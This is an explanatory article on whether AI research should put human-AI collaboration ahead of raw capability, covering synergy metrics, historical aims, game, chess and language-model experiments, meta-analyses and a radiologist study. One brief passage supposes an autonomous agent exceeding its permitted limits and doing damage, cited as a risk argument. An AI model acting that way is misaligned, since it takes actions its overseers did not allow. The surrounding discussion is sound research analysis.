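# Human-AI collaboration as a research goal, compared with raw capability

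## What does it mean to put collaboration ahead of raw capability?

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the result and respond to each other. A programmer who trades drafts of a function with a coding assistant is collaborating in this sense, and so is a doctor who questions a model's reading of a scan and gets a revised one back. Much AI research aims instead to build systems that perform tasks better and need less human help. Some computer scientists and economists think this is the wrong emphasis, and that AI that works well with people should come first, or at least get much more effort than it does now. This view, the collaboration-centred priority, is easy to accept while AI systems are weaker than the people who use them, but harder to defend when the system alone does better than the person, or better than the two together.

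### One task, done two ways

Suppose a householder is making an insurance claim after a burst pipe. In one arrangement, the householder sends the policy and photographs to an AI system, which works out what is covered, prices the damage, and completes and submits the form. This is automation, the use of AI to do a task in place of a person. In the other arrangement, the system drafts a list of damaged items and points out that the policy excludes anything kept in the cellar. The householder replies that the rug in the photograph was upstairs that week, and decides that the scratched table is not worth arguing over. The system then recalculates the total. This is augmentation, the use of AI to raise what a person can do, with the person still doing part of the work. It is also collaboration, because each contribution changed the next one. A searchable price list would have augmented the householder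 too, but using one would not usually be called collaboration.

The two arrangements differ in autonomy, which is how much the system does without a person directing, checking or correcting it. They need not differ in capability, which is how well an AI system performs tasks, because the same model could serve in both. Researchers usually measure capability with no person taking part. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something designers choose and grade it by the user's role. Their five roles, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to regulated industries, run from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can edit its work or take over at any point, while an observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

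In practice, people conflate autonomy with capability. Most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests. This is partly reasonable, since nobody gains much by leaving an agent alone with work it cannot do. But a developer can give a weak system full autonomy, with bad results, or use a very strong one as a collaborator.

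Collaboration, as defined here, does not require the AI to be an equal, and specialists disagree about whether to call it a teammate. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes current AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided people keep the leading role and the final authority. Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman worry that calling AI a teammate puts that authority at risk.

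### Two ways to score a team

Suppose a person working alone scores H on some task, an AI system working alone scores A, and the two together score T. Two quantities then describe how well the team has done:

- Gain over the person = T − H
- Synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the higher of the two solo scores

Both come from the experimental literature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used them to pool the results of 106 experiments, and called them "human augmentation" and "human-AI synergy".

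Suppose a person scores 70 on a task, an AI scores 80 and the two together score 85. The team's gain over the person alone is 85 − 70 = 15, and its synergy, the margin over the AI alone, is 85 − 80 = 5, so it succeeds on both measures. If the same person then works with a better model that scores 90 alone, and the team's score rises to 88, the gain rises to 18 but the synergy falls to 88 − 90 = −2. The new model therefore helps the person more than the old one did, even though the person now lowers the score by two points compared with the model working alone.

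When the AI is stronger than the human, the two measures differ by A − H, the AI's solo score minus the human's, so the difference grows as models improve. Synergy holds steady only if the team's score rises as much as the AI's solo score. In the example, the AI improved by ten points and the team by three.

Real experiments produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake and, in a separate task, classified photographs of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

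| Case | Person alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Together (T) | Gain over the person | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, weaker AI | 70 | 80 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Invented example, stronger AI | 70 | 90 | 88 | 18 | −2 |
| Fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs (% correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

The AI helped people more with the reviews than with the birds, but only the bird team did better than its stronger member working alone.

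Which measure matters depends on what would happen without the team. Where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the realistic alternative is the person alone, so gain is the relevant measure. Where an organisation is free to hand the task over, synergy matters more. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most people expect the combination to beat both parties, since otherwise they would just use the better one. The two measures can differ in sign. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pools newer experiments with generative AI, reports a positive average gain and a negative average synergy. Synergy is also harder to measure, because it requires testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in that analysis came with a test of the AI alone, so for most of them it is unknown whether the person improved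 on what the AI could do by itself.

Neither formula fully measures a team's worth. Unless the score includes time, a team that ties with the AI has a synergy of zero whether it takes up an afternoon of someone's work or a minute. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled results don't establish what happens later to people's learning and skills. Some tasks may also be impossible for either the person or the AI alone, which leaves no solo score to subtract.

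### Where the two aims come from

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing, is a famous early statement of the ambition to build machines that match people. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. He then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Turing wanted a workable question about thinking, not an economic programme, but the machine in his game succeeds by taking a person's place, and nobody works with it. He ends the paper with the hope that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

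Ten years later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out the other aim in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wanted a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He based the argument partly on a log of his own working hours, kept in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting figures, plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the proposed division of labour follows directly from the log.

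Licklider did not count every system with a person in it as a partnership. Some large computer installations of the time were meant to run alone and kept operators only for the functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these "semi-automatic", and by that standard an agent whose output an employee merely approves is semi-automatic too. He also conceded that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and defended symbiosis as the best use of a "fairly long interim" before then. Researchers in an Air Force study had guessed that machines would do little serious thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. So one of the founding arguments for collaboration was meant to apply only for a limited period, and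 much of the current disagreement is about whether that period has ended.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, stated the aim more generally in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and methods of work. In his example, an architect uses a screen three feet wide to try out a building on a steep hillside. The architect proposes walls and floors, and the computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", redraws the view and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then takes the glare into account while continuing the design. In the notation above, Engelbart was trying to raise T, and A mattered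 only so far as it helped to do that. Better training or a better working method could raise T with no change to the machine.

The best-known modern statement of the opposite aim comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the Charter appeared in April 2018, The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), took it to mean that OpenAI wanted machines smarter than people. The definition combines autonomy and capability, which Feng and colleagues separate. A system that doubled the output of every worker who used it, but could do nothing without the worker, would not qualify as AGI, however valuable it was.

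OpenAI's more recent language, though not necessarily its spending, is closer to Licklider's. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission without the Charter's definition and listed "Empowerment" among its principles. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the human role as setting direction, making trade-offs and applying judgment, and its *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, says that AI should maximise human empowerment.

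### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for collaboration do not all want the same thing. Four claims in particular are often confused, though they would require a laboratory to do very different things.

The mildest claim is that collaboration deserves a larger share of research effort. A laboratory that agreed would move some of its staff, computing power and data budget to work such as learning from long working sessions with users, and would continue the rest of its programme. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster call for such a shift in one field, AI research. They propose "co-improvement", which means building AI that does this research with human researchers instead of improving itself without them. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson give an economic reason for a wider shift with their idea of "pro-worker AI", which makes human skill and expertise more valuable.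 Supporting the claim requires evidence that an additional researcher or hour of computing would do more good on collaboration than elsewhere.

Putting collaboration first can also mean changing how AI is tested. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should evaluate humans and AI as a team, rather than measure progress mainly by pitting an AI alone against a human alone. Other researchers call such tests centaur evaluations. A laboratory would have to recruit participants and measure how well they do with the system. Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests as a cheap first screen, use simulated users for quick design work, and save studies with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They grant that these studies are far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions. A company could adopt the whole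 scheme and still build fully autonomous agents, though it would know more about the alternatives.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that systems in which people and agents work together should come before agents that complete tasks with no human intervention. A laboratory that followed this would have to hold back autonomous products, at least in complex real-world settings, until they met some standard of reliability. The paper's reasons are that language models fabricate information, that they misread vague instructions, and that the law does not make clear who is responsible for an autonomous agent's mistakes. The first two are technical defects, and the claim weakens as developers fix them. The boundary between collaboration and autonomy is also less clear than the definition suggests, since one of the paper's own examples of autonomy,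 the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, works with "minimal developer input" rather than none.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) makes the strongest claim. It argues that risks to people grow with the control they cede to an agent, and that developers should therefore never build fully autonomous ones. A laboratory that accepted this would have to give up such agents however well they performed. The prohibition is narrower than the title may suggest, because the paper defines "fully autonomous" as able to write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. An agent that processed insurance claims from start to finish within fixed limits might well be permissible, even though it would still be automation.

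Evidence for one of these claims can fail to support the others, or even count against them. If an agent exceeds its permitted limits and does damage, that supports the prohibition, but it does not show that people and AI do better work together. Experiments that found negative synergy would weaken the case for putting collaborative systems first on grounds of performance, but they would strengthen the case for evaluating teams, since only a test that includes the team could have revealed the loss. A large gain over the person's own performance is not enough to decide how a laboratory should divide its budget, because a more capable model might have produced a larger gain.

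### Why the aims compete, and where they meet

Researchers and computing power are limited, so the three months a group spends on letting users correct an agent halfway through a job are not available for making the agent need fewer corrections. The training signal, the feedback from which a system learns which of its outputs were good, is a less obvious and perhaps more important constraint. A computer can grade many answers to a mathematics problem in the time a person takes to read one, so training without people is faster. But if the grader rewards only the final answer and there is no user to reply, a model gains nothing by asking which of two readings of an instruction the user meant, and does better to guess. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, although a good partner also has to ask questions and express uncertainty.

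Still, the two aims overlap a good deal. A model with more knowledge and fewer errors gives the person better material to work with, which is why the gain in the invented example rose from 15 to 18 when the AI improved. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in their 2026 analysis that AI raised people's performance more where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, although they caution that this comparison does not establish a cause. Some skills of a good partner are also useful to an unattended agent. For example, an agent that can detect when it lacks information will make fewer blunders whether or not there is anyone to ask.

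A laboratory can also pursue both aims in a single plan. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes a goal that combines building an automated AI researcher with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". The two aims conflict again when the company has to divide its staff and computing power between them.

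## Does a more capable model make a better partner?

More capable models generally seem to help people more, but experiments with classifiers, game-playing agents and language models have also found cases in which the model that performed better alone was the worse partner. How hard it is to choose between capability and collaboration as research goals depends on how consistently they improve together. If every improvement in a model's solo performance also made it a better partner, a laboratory could achieve both goals by working on capability alone.

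### Accuracy where nobody uses it

Suppose a person decides 100 cases with advice from an AI. The AI has high confidence in 60 of them, and the person accepts its answers there. It has low confidence in the other 40, so the person ignores it and solves them alone, getting 34 right. Model A is right in 90 per cent of cases in both groups, so it gets 54 of the 60 high-confidence cases right and the team scores 54 + 34 = 88. Model B is right in 59 of the 60 high-confidence cases but only 26 of the other 40. Alone, it scores 85 to Model A's 90, but its team scores 59 + 34 = 93.

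Model B makes nearly all its mistakes on cases that the person would solve anyway. A hypothetical Model C matches B on the confident cases and gets 36 of the other 40 right. It scores 95 alone, ten more than B, but its team scores 93, the same as B's, because the person never uses the ten extra right answers. The person would do better to accept everything from Model C, but would first have to learn that its low-confidence answers are usually right.

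Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned this idea into a training objective. Their AI gives an answer and a confidence, p, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving costs a further λ in time and effort, and a person who solves is right with probability a. Accepting is then worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which works out as:

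p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the paper's main setting, the person is never wrong (a = 1). A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake subtracts 1, and solving the task oneself subtracts 0.5. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer is therefore 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Even a perfect decision-maker should accept an answer that is 75 per cent likely to be right, because checking it takes away half the value of a correct decision.

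If q is the probability that the AI gives to the true answer, the team's expected utility on a case is:

- (1 + β)q − β, if the person accepts
- (1 + β)a − β − λ, if the person solves

The AI's answer does not appear in the second line, but standard training still rewards the model for being right on the cases that line covers. A simple model that cannot be right everywhere may be less accurate on the accepted cases as a result. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximize the team's expected utility.

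The gains were small. The paper used only simulated users, with two invented datasets and four real ones covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. With simple linear models, expected utility rose by between 0 and 0.066 on the real datasets. It rose by about 0.1 on an invented dataset built to illustrate the problem, while the model's own accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points. The gains were larger when the simulated user was less reliable. On one of the credit datasets, the gain was 0.013 with a user who was always right and 0.133 with one who was right 80 per cent of the time.

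Even these figures overstate the method's benefit, because expected utility assumes the model's confidence is accurate. When Bansal and colleagues counted the payoffs from decisions that were actually right or wrong, the new models did worse than the ordinary ones on all four real datasets, by 0.019 to 0.075. On the same credit dataset, the retrained linear model had low confidence in every prediction, so the perfect person solved every case and got a payoff of 0.5, the same as with no AI.

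One result on invented data is more persuasive. A small neural network reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the team it formed with a simulated person earned only 0.854 out of a possible 1. Since neither made mistakes, the whole loss must have come from the person redoing correct answers, in about 29 of every 100 cases. Retraining the network for the team cut its accuracy by ten percentage points but raised the team's actual payoff by 0.057. The paper therefore shows that the most accurate model can be the worse partner, although it does not offer a reliable method for finding a better one.

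### What happened in games

Games let researchers study partners who act at the same time and have to anticipate each other. Many of the best-known game-playing agents of the 2010s learned through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Self-play works well in competitive games, where a human's mistakes only make the agent's job easier. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that should earn it at least 3, and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a shared reward of 8, but the human takes the wrong branch and they get 1.

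Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it, repeating this as many times as they can. The researchers trained some agents through self-play or within a population of other agents, and others with a model of a human player built from about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen. The human model was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating one action until a random move freed it.

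Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. Overall, agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than either alternative. They led in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The self-play agents had learned rigid routines. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

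The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, perhaps because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. Carroll and colleagues concede that the human model may have helped only by exposing agents to more varied situations. If so, broad enough training might recover most of the loss without any data from people. Later results in the same game are mixed. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that learned a range of conventions for sharing the work. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored higher with them than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of an agent that had trained with a varied pool of AI partners and still ignored a player who wanted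 to cook only tomatoes. It put onions in the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

In the card game Hanabi, two players try to build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each sees the other's cards but not their own, and may give only a few limited hints. Agents that practise together can therefore invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention some that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected average scores from earlier papers, including these:

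| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA (learned) | 22.7 | 1.0 | not reported |
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The earlier papers tested their agents under different conditions, so small differences in score mean little. But the three agents that scored about 24 with copies of themselves scored from 3.0 to 22.5 with unfamiliar agents. The rule-based agent did about half as well as Other-Play when each was paired with its own copy, but nearly as well when each was paired with people.

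In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 people each play three games with Other-Play, a learned agent designed for unfamiliar partners, and three with SmartBot, the best rule-based agent, without telling them which was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the players preferred SmartBot on nearly every question. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that the players found Other-Play unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

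This is limited evidence against capability. Other-Play and SmartBot score 24.1 and 23.0 with copies of themselves, so there was little difference in strength to carry over to play with people, and 29 people are too few to reveal a small effect. The study does show that team performance and how much people like their partner are separate questions. A follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), found that a team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than some features of the agent's play, such as how varied its actions were. These preferences matter wherever people are free to stop using a system they dislike.

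Chess allows a cleaner test, because ordinary games give an independent measure of strength. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong engines with Maia, an engine that imitates weak human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it. In the other, called "hand and brain", the stronger partner named a type of piece and the weaker one chose the move. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that in this format he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

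The researchers built three engines designed to account for a weak partner. They paired each engine with Maia, the weak partner, and played it against a team made up of Leela, a superhuman engine, and an identical Maia. A draw counted as half a win.

| Engine | Share of wins against Leela, ordinary chess | Share of wins against Leela's team, coin-toss format |
|---|---|---|
| Expector: looks two moves ahead, allowing for who might make them | 14.0% | 66.5% |
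| Tree: searches ahead using Maia's own judgments | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Attuned: Leela with extra training on games by mixed teams | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| Maia itself | 0.0% | 7.5% |

All three engines also beat Leela's team at hand and brain, scoring between 55 and 60 per cent. Maia's poor result shows that not every weak engine suits a weak partner. The Expector's own moves gave up slightly more winning chances than Leela's did, 1.37 points per move against 1.16. But the Maia on its team gave up only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

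Some of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which has nothing to do with being a good partner. A version of the Expector that only set traps won 62.5 per cent, and one that only helped its own partner won 57 per cent. The skill was also narrow, as the Expector lost when Hamade and colleagues gave it a different engine that was as strong as Maia but played in a different style. They did not test this with people, though the Expector beat Leela's team significantly with 18 of 23 engines that imitated particular human players.

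### What happens with language models

The game agents had trained on either no human play or a small sample of it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people can tell them what they want, so they won't necessarily fail in the same ways. The evidence for language models is more mixed.

*ChatBench* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 396 questions, both without a user and in more than 7,000 conversations with users. The models' accuracy without a user did not predict how accurate users were when working with them. A user may leave out part of the question, misread a correct answer or talk the model out of it, and a test that gives the model the full question cannot detect these problems.

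*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) examined whether some people are better than others at working with AI, using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without the same two models. Its statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and, separately, each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI. The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. The most able people still scored highest overall, while the less able gained most from the help.

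That finding is about people, and does not show that a model also has two separate abilities. The comparison between the models is more relevant. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these improvements synergy, although in the terms used here they are gains over the person. *your smartest employees might be your worst ai collaborators* (2025), a blog post about the study, reports that GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on its own and Llama 39 per cent. If those figures are right, GPT-4o's 32-point lead shrank to six points once people were involved. Some shrinkage would happen even if GPT-4o were as good a partner as its solo score suggests, because people already knew the answers to many questions that GPT-4o could answer and Llama could not.

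*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models collaborate, although with other models as partners. It gave 32 language models small mazes to solve. In the solo test, one model received two copies of a maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to combine them. In the paired test, two copies of the same model each received one of the half-hidden maps, and they had to talk and agree on every move. The pair had the same information as the solo model, and the partners were equally capable, so any drop in performance came from having to work together.

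Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. In one failure, one copy of Grok-3 gave each square's row first and the other read the column first, so they discussed different squares. The drop was especially large for some distilled models, smaller models trained to reproduce the outputs of larger ones. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering usually did better in pairs, though Grok-3 did worse than the smaller Grok-3-mini. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well have closed the gap on mazes this small. A human partner might also have noticed the confusion over rows and columns, or caused a different misunderstanding.

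Anthropic's own system card for a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), states that when people used the model interactively for coding, "the benefits of the model were less clear". Some found it too slow. It did better when people gave it a long task and left it to work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) quotes the passage as a sign that developers are not optimising models for people who stay involved. The company had an interest in making this claim because it was announcing a model for real-time collaboration.

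The remark is weak evidence. It comes from a section that Anthropic describes as illustrative, based on the impressions of its staff and some outside testers. Anthropic also reports only that the benefits were less clear, not that Claude Mythos Preview was a worse partner than earlier models, and slowness is a different problem from misunderstanding the user. In the same section, researchers describe brainstorming with the model as they would with a colleague, and say that it sometimes caught things they had missed. But engineers also reported that its mistakes had become subtler and took longer to check, and that its notes left out context the reader needed. Those complaints are closer to the problem in the worked example, where the person could not tell which of the AI's answers to rely on.

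### Could capability be enough?

There is a strong case that general capability will supply most of what a good partner needs. A more capable language model should be better at working out what someone meant, noticing when that person has misunderstood and explaining a result clearly. GPT-4o helped people more than Llama, the larger models in the maze study usually cooperated better, and Vaccaro and colleagues' latest pooled results also suggest that capability helps. The chess engines could not become better partners in this way. Leela could become much stronger at chess without learning anything about how weak players go wrong, because nothing in its training involved them.

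Capability improves collaboration only if training encourages a model to use its abilities to collaborate. A model may be able to tell that a reader lacks context and still write notes that assume it. Thinking Machines Lab argues that making a model larger will make it both smarter and a better collaborator, provided that interaction is built into the model rather than added by separate software.

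None of these studies can show how much general ability and training for collaboration each contribute, because none varies both. Riedl and Weidmann compared a stronger model with a weaker one, but did not test a version of either with extra training for working with people. Carroll and colleagues varied the training but not the agent's general ability. A better experiment would use a small and a large model from the same family, and add a version of each with extra training for collaboration but the same solo score. Researchers would randomly assign people to the four models and measure how each person and each model did alone and together.

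Suppose the ordinary small model's team scores 70, and the extra training raises that to 76. Suppose also that the ordinary large model's team scores 80. If the extra training adds six points there too, greater capability does not supply the skill of partnership, at least at that size. If it adds only one point, the larger model had already learned most of that skill without the extra training, and a laboratory could reasonably rely on scale to improve collaboration. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, so the experiment would need repeating as models improve.

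To decide how to spend a fixed budget, a laboratory should also compare a model given extra collaboration training with one on which the developer spent the same amount improving capability. People would need enough time with each model. In the Hanabi experiment, scores were higher in the second set of games than in the first, whichever agent came second, so a low score in a single short session could reflect people's unfamiliarity with the agent rather than its quality as a partner.

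## Do people and AI together outperform AI alone?

On average, people and AI together do not outperform AI alone. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments with generative AI, found that synergy was negative overall, although people did better with AI than without it. Results varied a lot, and the cases in which teams did outperform AI alone have some features in common.

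### What the pooled experiments found

AI agents did nearly all of the review. Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules in advance and began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations forwards and backwards from every paper they accepted, which produced 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers, from which they extracted 1,955 results. Papers qualified if they were in English, were peer-reviewed, and reported how people performed both alone and with a generative AI. The process repeats on a schedule, so the averages change as new experiments appear.

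Experiments measure performance in different units, such as marks, minutes or quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted all the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If exam scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

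Teams outperformed the person alone by an average of g = 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). On that exam, AI would add about five points, enough to lift an average person above roughly 70 per cent of those working without it. The average synergy was g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so a typical team would score three or four points below its better member working alone. The synergy figure comes from only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. In some of them, the person was better than the AI, so a team could beat the AI and still have negative synergy.

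The same researchers' 2024 review found much the same with older AI. Its 370 results came from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted rather than generating text or images. The gain was 0.64 and the synergy was −0.23. The two reviews share almost no experiments, which makes their agreement more convincing. The newer synergy figure is lower, but its confidence interval includes the older one, so there is no good evidence that teams have fallen further behind.

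In the 2026 review, AI outperformed people, and helped them most, mainly on decision tasks. On creative tasks, people and AI performed about equally well alone. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a job had larger gains and better synergy than other teams. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the 2024 review found combinations most promising where people outperformed the AI and where the task was to create content.

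These comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. The features also overlap. For example, experiments that divided the work might also have recruited more professionals, and crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. "Better synergy" can also mean a smaller loss rather than a gain.

The averages have weaknesses too. About 93 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so an average is a poor predictor for any particular job. Small experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, rechecked another 30 per stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts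 and 83 per cent on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted numbers. Removing the most unusual experiments shrank the gain to 0.45 and the loss to −0.20.

### Why a person can make a strong AI worse

It may seem odd that adding a person who knows something could lower the score. A simple model shows how it happens. An AI answers a set of questions, and a person reviews each answer and either keeps it or replaces it. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The person fixes a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then:

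T = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The first term covers correct answers that survive the review, and the second covers errors that the person fixes. Subtracting *a*, the AI's own accuracy, gives the team's advantage over the AI:

T − a = (1 − a)c − aw

The team therefore beats the AI only if (1 − a)c > aw, or equivalently, c/w > a/(1 − a). As the AI improves, the person has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil, so they have to become more discerning for the team just to match the AI.

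The table illustrates this with a hypothetical reviewer who fixes 40 per cent of the AI's errors and changes 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, a ratio of 8.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors fixed per 1,000 answers | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 | Team's accuracy | Ratio c/w needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | 9 |
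| 99% | 4 | about 50 | about 94.5% | 99 |

The same reviewer raises the weakest AI's accuracy by 8.5 points and lowers the strongest AI's by about 4.5. Even a reviewer who caught every error would improve the strongest AI's accuracy only if they made fewer than one in 99 of its correct answers wrong.

Real reviewers would not behave the same way with all three systems. People may learn to overrule a better AI less often, which lowers *w*. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, which also lowers *c*. The result depends on whether the person can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. On a yes-or-no question, someone who overrules the AI at random has a ratio of 1 and will worsen the results of any AI that is right more than half the time.

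The experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs fits this pattern. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, so people needed a ratio above 2.7. They exceeded it with the birds, which they could judge well themselves, but not with the reviews.

### Radiologists who had information the AI lacked

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By early 2026, radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, according to Knowable Magazine. Radiologists plausibly have an advantage over AI, because they often know things about the patient that are not in the image.

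In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested that advantage with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For some cases, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers scored all the assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

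The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history moved their estimates about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, as their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to those predictions when they could see them. The AI's help improved their assessments when it gave a disease a very low probability and harmed them when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

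To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a disease is present, because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added on that scale:

reported log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Underweighting alone would reduce the AI's benefit but could not make it harmful. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading.

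Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the chance at 30 per cent. An AI estimates 40 per cent from the same shadow. Because 40 per cent is well above the usual rate of 10 per cent, the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as new evidence of disease and raises their own. But the AI's estimate may be based only on evidence the radiologist had already counted.

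Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, allowing for the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases were best left to the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. Even where the AI's predictions helped radiologists most, the AI alone did better than radiologists who used them. Radiologists spent 2.8 minutes on a typical patient, and slightly longer when they could see the predictions.

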